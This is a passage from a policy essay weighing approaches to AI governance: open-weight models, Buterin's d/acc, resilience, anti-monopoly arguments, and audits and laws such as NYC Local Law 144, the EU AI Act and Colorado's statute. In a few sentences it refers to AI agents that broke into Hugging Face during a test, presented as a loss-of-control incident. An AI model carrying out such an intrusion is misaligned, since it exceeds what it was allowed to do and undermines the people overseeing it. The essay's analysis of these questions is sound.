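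Howard adds that some of the people left out would steal a model through bribery or blackmail, and others would maneuver their way into the companies or the licensing board. He also thinks that enforcing a limit on training would require surveillance of personal computers, because people can train a model together over the internet. Like many supporters of restraint, he assumes that AI may become extremely powerful; otherwise, it would matter much less who had the full model.

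A company that controls access to a model can change the model's behavior without telling users. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls that researchers criticized Anthropic for doing this and that the company then reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept the old version. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism," in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

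Buterin shares the fear of centralized power but doubts that openness is enough. He argues for d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that do not need a central authority to run them. His examples include open-source vaccines, cheap devices that detect viruses in the air, and more secure software.

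He puts defense first for a political reason. When attacking is easy and defending is hard, frightened people look for a protector, who can end up permanently in charge. Making defense easy lets people stay safe without handing anyone that much power. So he criticizes both people who would spread AI widely without caring whether it favored attackers and people who would accept central control for the sake of safety. He thinks slowing everything down also fails, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

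The most serious objection to spreading power through open-weight models is that a copy of a model is of little use without computers to run it on. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that more intelligence has so far required more computing power, data and electricity, so AI has moved into ever larger data centers. A student and a technology giant could download the same model, but the giant could run a million copies.

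Howard replied in 2023 that the world's gaming machines had more computing power than was used for AI, and that gamers could pool theirs to train open models. He admitted this would be hard to organize, and data centers have grown a great deal since. A better reply is that open models give customers an alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. It also reports that China leads in open-weight systems, which can perform nearly as well as the top American ones for less money. Companies with that choice depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic, though how much less depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier.

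The objection Buterin took most seriously was that superintelligence may arrive before the defenses are ready. His first answer was liability, starting with users and extending to companies that offer or develop AI. It might also cover the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it. He was wary of more specific rules because they become outdated. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs already looked fragile to him in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their militaries, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

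If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. This would be much harsher than Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Buterin would use it only in an emergency.

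### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor propose another alternative to controlling who may build AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology and recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main defense against catastrophe. Their proposed measures extend beyond computer security to protecting democratic institutions and civil society, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

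Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions on who may have AI, which they call nonproliferation, would last. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and the basic techniques are widely known. In a 2026 essay, they estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. A government that insisted on keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers could publish.

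Their other reason is the loss of liberty. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The administration's ban on the two Anthropic models meets all three criteria. Amodei's proposed law meets the first two, but Congress would have to pass it, so by this test it is less extraordinary than the ban, which the White House imposed without a law.

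Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on protecting the targets of attacks. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. To prevent biological attacks, governments could screen orders of synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which an attacker would need even with a chatbot's instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan also want security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which have weak defenses.

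Kapoor and Narayanan's essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its capabilities can surprise even its developers, which makes it hard to prepare defenses against the next model. They reply that many defenses work regardless of the attacker. A patched server, for example, resists both human hackers and AI agents. This is a fair answer for familiar kinds of attack, but the record of fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer just finds flaws, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a whole attack.

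Resilience also needs a capable government, because agencies, legislatures and thousands of local institutions would have to spend money and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. They think this weakness is one reason restrictions look attractive, since a president can impose them alone. But they argue that the government has to improve anyway, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could suddenly defeat a policy of restriction.

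The case for resilience is compatible with some other measures. Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, which is also one of the arguments for pacing. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A city could therefore follow all of their advice and still keep its ban on facial recognition.

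### Where the arguments conflict

Aschenbrenner and Howard both oppose slowing AI down by law, but their proposals are incompatible. Aschenbrenner wanted American AI companies to guard their research against Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to end up running the most important project itself. Howard wants the most capable models to be open to everyone, including China.

A national race tends to favor companies that are already large, since they can train the best models soonest. The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 29 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The government increasingly depends on private firms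 to assess and control powerful AI, according to a report described in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). The government will struggle to check companies it needs both to beat China and to judge whether their own models are safe.

The administration has been inconsistent in its support for open models. Its July 2025 action plan called for leading open models "founded on American values" and described their worth as partly geostrategic (FedScoop, 2025). But in August 2026 the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). In November two senior House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers.

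The two lawmakers want open models to help the United States compete with China. They worry that cheap Chinese models are making foreign companies dependent on China. The lawmakers would see it as a loss if an American business ran a Chinese model on its own machines, while someone who supports open models in order to spread power might be glad, because the business would no longer need OpenAI.

Supporters of racing and of resilience also draw opposite conclusions from America's short lead. Sacks thinks a lead of six to nine months is too small to risk on regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan think that if rivals can catch up within months, nobody can keep dangerous capabilities to themselves for long, so governments should use the time to prepare for those capabilities to spread. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a lead also gives less lasting control than supporters of the geopolitical argument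 assume.

The liberal argument fits awkwardly with the other two. Export controls and sudden bans are forms of prior permission, even when a president uses them to win a race. And Thierer's principle protects a company that keeps its model secret as much as a student who downloads an open one. If a single developer came to dominate under light regulation without breaking any law, a believer in permissionless innovation would have little reason to object, while Howard and Buterin would have a great deal to object to. Opposing licenses would not be enough to fix the problem they saw.

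## The case for limiting the largest firms at any speed

The anti-monopoly camp argues that slowing AI down would leave the main problem unsolved. If four companies control the computers, models and apps that everyone else needs, halving the pace of research would leave them in control. The camp's main organizations include the Open Markets Institute, a nonprofit in Washington and Brussels that campaigns against monopolies, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies. Much of the history the camp draws on comes from two economists, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

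### How AI companies come to depend on larger ones

An AI developer needs chips, a cloud company that rents them out in data centers, training data, and a way to reach customers. Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in 2023 that the large technology companies owned or controlled most of what it takes to dominate AI, according to AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain*.

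*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's main report on the subject, describes how this worked for the best-known newcomers. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20 percent as of mid-2025. Anthropic made deals with Amazon and Google. The companies that seemed most likely to challenge the technology giants were also renting computing power from them.

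Cheaper AI might not reduce dependence on the largest firms. Cloud companies profit if computing stays scarce, but if it becomes cheap, the advantage passes to companies that can put AI into products people already use, such as Google's search engine, Microsoft's office software and Apple's phones. The dependence also spreads through middlemen. The consulting firm Deloitte has a partnership with Google's cloud business, so Google's Gemini is the easiest model for it to sell to a government agency. The agency may then come to rely on Google without having chosen it.

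The Trump administration sees no such problem. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that the country was blessed with at least five frontier labs that overtook one another every week (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). If five labs shared the market equally, its HHI would be 5 × 20² = 2,000, which US agencies would call highly concentrated. Baasch has a point that market shares don't show how often the lead changes hands. But five competing labs can all rent their computers from the same two or three companies.

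### From economic to political power

A government that keeps its records on one company's cloud will hesitate to confront that company. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* argues that European governments and businesses depend so heavily on Amazon and Microsoft that they risk outages and foreign interference. The European Commission addressed part of this concern on December 8, 2026, when it designated both companies' cloud services as gatekeepers, a status that gives large platforms extra duties under EU law.

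Companies can also threaten to invest elsewhere. Indiana exempts data centers from sales tax for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 percent on their electricity. Some of these threats may be bluffs, since the Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites could not think of a site the company had chosen because of tax incentives. Brennan and colleagues conclude that states have more bargaining power than they use.

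Lobbying is another part of the case. In January 2025 Virginia lawmakers from both parties proposed several bills on the costs and oversight of data centers. A political action committee connected to an industry group gave state lawmakers more than $100,000, and all but one of the bills failed. The one that passed would only have allowed reviews of how data centers affect water and farmland, and the governor vetoed it. The donations may not be why the bills failed, because lawmakers also wanted the jobs and investment.

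The media depend on the same companies. A newspaper that gets its readers through a search engine can hardly leave it, even if the search engine starts answering readers' questions itself. Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) warns that a few companies' control of AI would worsen the decline of journalism and the distortion of political debate. A company in that position could affect what voters learn about the laws it was lobbying against.

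Still, large companies often lose in court and in elections, even though their economic size gives them a great deal of influence. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and voters approved dozens of restrictions on data centers in the midterms.

### Acemoglu and Johnson on countervailing power

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. In Britain's early factories, owners took most of the gains for decades, and workers did much better only after they had organized and won political rights. Johnson told MIT News that automation went well in the past when it came with new tasks for people and "sufficient countervailing power in society." Groups such as unions and voters have countervailing power when they can make owners share the gains or change their plans.

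Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Big tech is bad. Big A.I. will be worse*, argue that these forces have since disappeared or become much weaker. Generative AI also requires more money than textile factories and steel mills did, so Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already taken most of the obvious opportunities. They think the economic and democratic damage worsen each other, because people who grow rich from a technology gain more say over how it develops and may then steer it in ways that weaken everyone else.

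They also claim that control of information by a few has historically led to political and economic oppression. Causation could easily run the other way, since rulers who already have power tend to seize control of information.

Businesses often reply that competition forces them to automate, an objection Gans discusses in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that companies chose differently in places where workers had more power. If so, splitting one AI company into three might do little for workers, because all three would face the same pressure to cut costs. The history in *Power and Progress* supports giving other people power over the owners more than it supports increasing the number of owners.

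### Against a company-led slowdown and national champions

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Supporters of restraint could take heart from this, but an anti-monopolist would be alarmed that so few people could announce a new direction for the industry so quickly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

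Brennan and colleagues had complained a year earlier that most safety work was voluntary and led by the industry, and that fear of human extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The Hugging Face breach weakens the complaint about attention, because it made loss of control look less hypothetical, but it strengthens the complaint about self-regulation, because OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue.

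The camp accepts some slowdowns. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* would stop large new data centers until the law protected nearby communities and people who pay electricity bills. A lasting halt could slow frontier AI more than Anthropic's 14-day wait.

Anti-monopolists also reject national champions, companies that a government favors because they compete with foreign rivals. According to Brennan and colleagues, opponents of regulation used the race with China to argue against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. The race has since become an argument for subsidies too. In a submission to the White House, the Open Markets Institute (2025) argued that a fairer market would serve American leadership and national security. That may be true over a decade, but supporters of racing worry about the next year or two, when breaking up a leading company could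 lose more time than it saved.

### Would more competition make AI less safe?

If competition already pushes developers to cut corners, adding competitors could make the problem worse. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement AI company employees signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In February, Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its safety policy, which Frontier Voices' *Competition* cites as a sign that commitments weaken under pressure.

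More developers can add risk even if each is as careful as before. Suppose every developer has a 10 percent chance each year of taking a dangerous shortcut, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n developers does so is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With three developers the chance is 27 percent, and with six it is 47 percent. But a single developer with a 30 percent chance would be more dangerous than the three careful ones together. A monopolist has less reason to hurry, but it also has no rivals to expose its mistakes, and its customers cannot leave. So the objection depends on whether a dominant company would use its freedom from competition to be careful.

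Agreement also becomes harder as the number of companies grows. A dozen labs might argue for months over a slower pace that four could endorse within hours, and the one that refused would have the most to gain.

The AI Now Institute replies that the law should require every developer to submit to independent testing, from the collection of data to the finished product. Companies would then compete as airlines do, on price and service but not by skipping maintenance. This is a good answer if someone enforces the rules. According to AI Now, only two federal agencies, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known in January 2025 to have the staff to investigate AI companies, and both have since lost many of those staff. Encouraging more developers is risky until agencies can inspect the existing ones.

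### Does frontier AI need giant companies?

Some economists think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several can. Suppose training a model costs F and answering each question costs c. If n companies each train a model and together answer q questions, their total cost is

nF + cq.

If training a model costs F, n companies that each train their own will spend (n − 1)F more on training than a single company would. At $1 billion per model, five companies would spend an extra $4 billion. A company with more users also collects more data, which may improve its model and attract still more users.

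Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe the same argument, which rests on costs and data, and reject it. The evidence since 2023 favors Goldstein and Salib, because several labs still compete at the frontier, but some could drop out if training costs keep rising.

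Many anti-monopoly proposals would leave the big data centers intact. AI Now would bar cloud companies from selling their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Independent developers could still rent as many chips as before. The difficulty is funding, because large technology companies supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI in 2023. If they could no longer invest, Google would lose the advantage of owning both a cloud and a leading model, but its challengers might lose the funding they need to compete.

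Where scale really is necessary, anti-monopolists have an older remedy, public utility regulation. *AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, proposes it for cloud computing. Providers would have to serve their customers on fair and equal terms, so Microsoft, for example, could not give its own AI team cheaper computing than it gave a rival. A stronger case for natural monopoly strengthens the case for rules like these and weakens the case for a breakup. But choosing regulation over a breakup means accepting that the monopoly will probably last.

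Governments could also build their own computing capacity. A letter published by Tech Oversight (2023) suggests public options alongside separation and equal treatment. The European Union announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" that would house 100,000 AI chips, far less than the $500 billion that the backers of Stargate, a private American venture, planned to invest. The EU plan could help universities and small companies much sooner than it could produce a rival to OpenAI. Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, encourages governments to build public data centers, and a country that did so to avoid relying on Amazon's cloud might still depend on Nvidia for chips.

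### Who would check the state?

A powerful company is better able than a weak one to refuse a government's demands. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company insisted on restricting the military's use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Frontier Voices reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that week. A government with several suppliers can turn to another when one refuses, so competition can weaken this check on government even as it limits the power of any one company.

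Size does not make companies resist government pressure, however. Google, which is far larger than Anthropic, changed its guidelines in February 2025 to allow the use of its AI for weapons and surveillance, despite employee protests. Large companies want government contracts and favorable decisions from regulators, which gives them reasons to cooperate. A state can also monitor its population more easily if it needs data from three companies instead of thirty.

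The harder problem is that a government can use antitrust law to punish its opponents. Brennan and colleagues think the Trump administration uses it mostly against companies it considers adversaries. A president could threaten to break up a company that refused to help with surveillance and leave an obedient one alone. Public computing carries a similar danger because officials who allocate chips can turn away the government's critics.

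Clear rules that apply to every company of a certain size would leave less room for favoritism. AI Now also wants to ban some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behavior, and such bans can apply to police forces as well as companies. Enforcement matters just as much, because a president can tell federal officials to drop a case against a friendly company but cannot give that order to a state attorney general or a customer who sues.

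## Whether rules made before deployment protect rights

Governments have harmed many people with automated systems that nobody had properly checked. The best-documented cases come from the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. Investigators and courts have established what went wrong in each, so their findings can be used to assess whether a rule made before deployment would have helped.

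### Benefits, debts and arrests

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare allowance applications for risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see why they had scored high. The authority then applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who could not document a small part of her own contribution to childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognized more than 40,000 as victims.

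Journalists, a few members of parliament and the families' lawyers exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayment policy until October 2019. A bias test before deployment would probably have revealed the use of nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. It would not have stopped the repayment policy, which had nothing to do with software, or protected the families whom fraud investigators singled out by hand.

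Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began at full scale in 2016, was used to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided a yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the second half. The system would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. She would then owe money unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

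A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt. The government stopped averaging income in November 2019, when it conceded a lawsuit that Deanna Amato had brought with help from a legal aid office. Litigation worked, but it took more than three years. Government lawyers had also checked the scheme before deployment. According to the royal commission's 2023 report, they warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, but officials went ahead anyway. To stop Robodebt, a rule would have had to make that advice public or give someone outside the department the power to act on it.

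The American cases involve police. Face-recognition software compares an image of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. A large database almost certainly contains lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of faces, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about 100 false matches, and the culprit may not be in the database. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software in 2019, many algorithms made false matches far more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

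In January 2020 Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched a blurry security camera image to his old driver's license photo. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. This added little independent evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the thief. He spent about 30 hours in custody. By January 2025 the Washington Post had identified at least eight such arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't disclose that they used the software.

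A ban like San Francisco's would have prevented Williams's arrest, but a weaker rule might not have. Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 that treated a facial recognition match as only a lead, yet in 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. Detroit's rules didn't address the actual mistake until Williams sued. The city settled in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a lineup that followed directly from one.

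Slowing frontier AI would have prevented none of these cases, because the Dutch model and the police software were narrow systems and Robodebt mostly did simple division. A law on AI might not have covered Robodebt, since the EU's AI Act is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. The cases support rules on how software is used, mainly by governments.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

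New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it within the year before use and must tell candidates about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit.

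The audit measures whether the tool favors some sexes or racial groups over others. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

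Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how well the law worked for people looking for a job. In fall 2023, 155 students searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

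Nobody can tell how many of the 95 percent of employers without an audit report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two companies could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." When they asked the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

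Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. Fines of up to $1,500 a day come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may explain why the published results look so good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.8.

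*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one is a percentage of ratios rather than of audits. If each audit reported 30 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 2.3 percent chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one low ratio.

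Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x further applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

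s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose 20 people of unknown sex had also applied in the example above. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, depending on how many of the 20 were selected. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Under the worst-case assumption about who was missing, 70 percent of the ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

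Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few past records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can meet the formal requirements without providing any information about the tool.

The city did little to enforce the law. It had brought no cases by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY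 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducts the bias audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

Enforcement may improve. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the city department to be more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. But the city would need a way to find out which employers use covered tools. It has similar trouble with its own software because it relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

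Local Law 144 is a poor test of whether rules made before deployment protect rights in general, because it has no pass mark, lets employers decide whether it covers them, and depends on complaints from applicants who may not know that a tool rejected them. A stricter law might do better, but it would probably face the same lobbying that helped to narrow this one.

### The EU's AI Act, now with later deadlines

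The AI Act starts with outright bans, which need no audit to work. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- score people on their social behavior and then treat them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
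- collect face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- use biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation

The Act also bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and suspects and for preventing serious threats. To use an exception, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. These rules would not have helped Williams, because Detroit's police searched with a recorded image after the theft.

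Most of the Act's protection for rights comes from its duties for high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. Many organizations must also assess how such a system will affect fundamental rights before they use it.

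The rights assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the organization to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organization must send the results to a regulator but does not need the regulator's approval. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to do the assessment.

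The Dutch tax authority would have had to name the groups at risk and say how its officials would oversee the model. This should have led it to consider the risk of discrimination by nationality, and to ask how anyone could oversee a score without knowing the reasons for it. But an agency determined to go ahead could have filed the form and still used the model, just as Australia's agency went ahead despite its legal advice.

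None of these high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main stated reasons were delays in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 |
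| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing, including the rights assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities and already on the market or in use | August 2, 2030 |

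In December 2026, then, the bans are in force without the checks on high-risk systems. The 16-month delay for uses such as hiring may also exempt some systems permanently, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The company can also keep selling new copies of the same model. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore escape the duties for as long as its developer did not significantly change its design. Public authorities do not get a permanent exemption, but a benefits agency that already uses a risk-scoring model has until August 2030 to comply.

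The European Union also made the rights assessment easier to complete by letting organizations refer to or copy parts of the assessment they have already done under data protection law. This avoids duplicate work but could also make the form easier to fill in without much thought.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used for important decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. It would have required risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

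The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements are mostly notice, disclosure, record-keeping, and a chance for people to have a human reconsider a decision. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Colorado therefore has no such rule in force in December 2026.

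The right to reconsideration may help an individual more than an audit does. A New Yorker rejected by a hiring tool can at best read a table of averages, while a Coloradan could ask a person to look again. But this only helps people who notice the mistake and have the energy to challenge it. Reconsidering one case also won't reveal that a tool rejects a whole group more often, since each rejection may look reasonable on its own. When Colorado dropped impact assessments, it removed the part of its law most likely to uncover that kind of discrimination.

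### What checks cost

Delay can also harm people's rights, because the alternative to software is usually a person, who may be tired or prejudiced. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on bail cases in New York City. Their simulation suggested that if judges had followed it, the city could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people before trial without an increase in crime, and could have reduced racial disparities too. Real judges might have ignored the algorithm or used it badly, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice. Still, if a tool like that is ready and a rule delays it for a year, some people will be jailed unnecessarily during that year.

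Local Law 144 does not address this. No law requires an employer to publish the biases of its human recruiters, so a candidate who avoids an automated tool cannot know whether a person would be fairer. Columbia News Service found that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York. Nobody outside these companies knows how good the tools were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' applicants are now better off.

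A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the wait. Suppose a proportion q of new tools are worse than the people they replace, and the rest are better by the same amount. A check takes t years and catches a proportion c of the bad tools. Without it, a bad tool would stay in use for T years before anyone stopped it. If the check never blocks a good tool, it does more good than harm when

q × c × T > (1 − q) × t.

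Robodebt lasted about three and a half years, so T is 3.5. If a check takes three months, t is 0.25. A perfect check (c = 1) would then be worthwhile if more than about 7 percent of tools were bad. A check that caught only one bad tool in ten would be worthwhile only if more than about 42 percent were bad. Supporters of quick deployment are right to complain about paperwork, since a check that catches nothing only causes delay. But their argument is much weaker against a short check that works, because bad systems can run for years. The calculation gives equal weight to a person wrongly chased for a debt and a person helped by a better decision. Anyone who believes the state has a special duty not to wrong people would set a lower threshold for requiring a check.

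Liability has a mixed record in these cases. Lawsuits ended Robodebt and won Detroit's residents a better rule, but Dutch courts backed the tax authority for years. Liability works best when one person can prove that a decision was wrong, and worst when the problem is visible only across thousands of decisions. An audit can find such a problem if the auditor has complete data, but it helps only if somebody acts on the result.

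### Why nobody has measured the effect

No study has yet isolated the effect of slower deployment on people's rights. One reason is that the strictest rules have not taken effect. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. New York's rule has been in force since 2023, but researchers do not know which employers use the tools it covers, so they cannot compare how applicants were treated before and after.

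Even with better records, a simple comparison between places would mislead. A city may pass a law because it has just had a scandal, and would then look worse than its neighbors for reasons unrelated to the law. A city that requires audits will also find more discrimination than one that does not. And most rules impose both a wait and a test, so if wrongful decisions fell, researchers could not tell which had helped.

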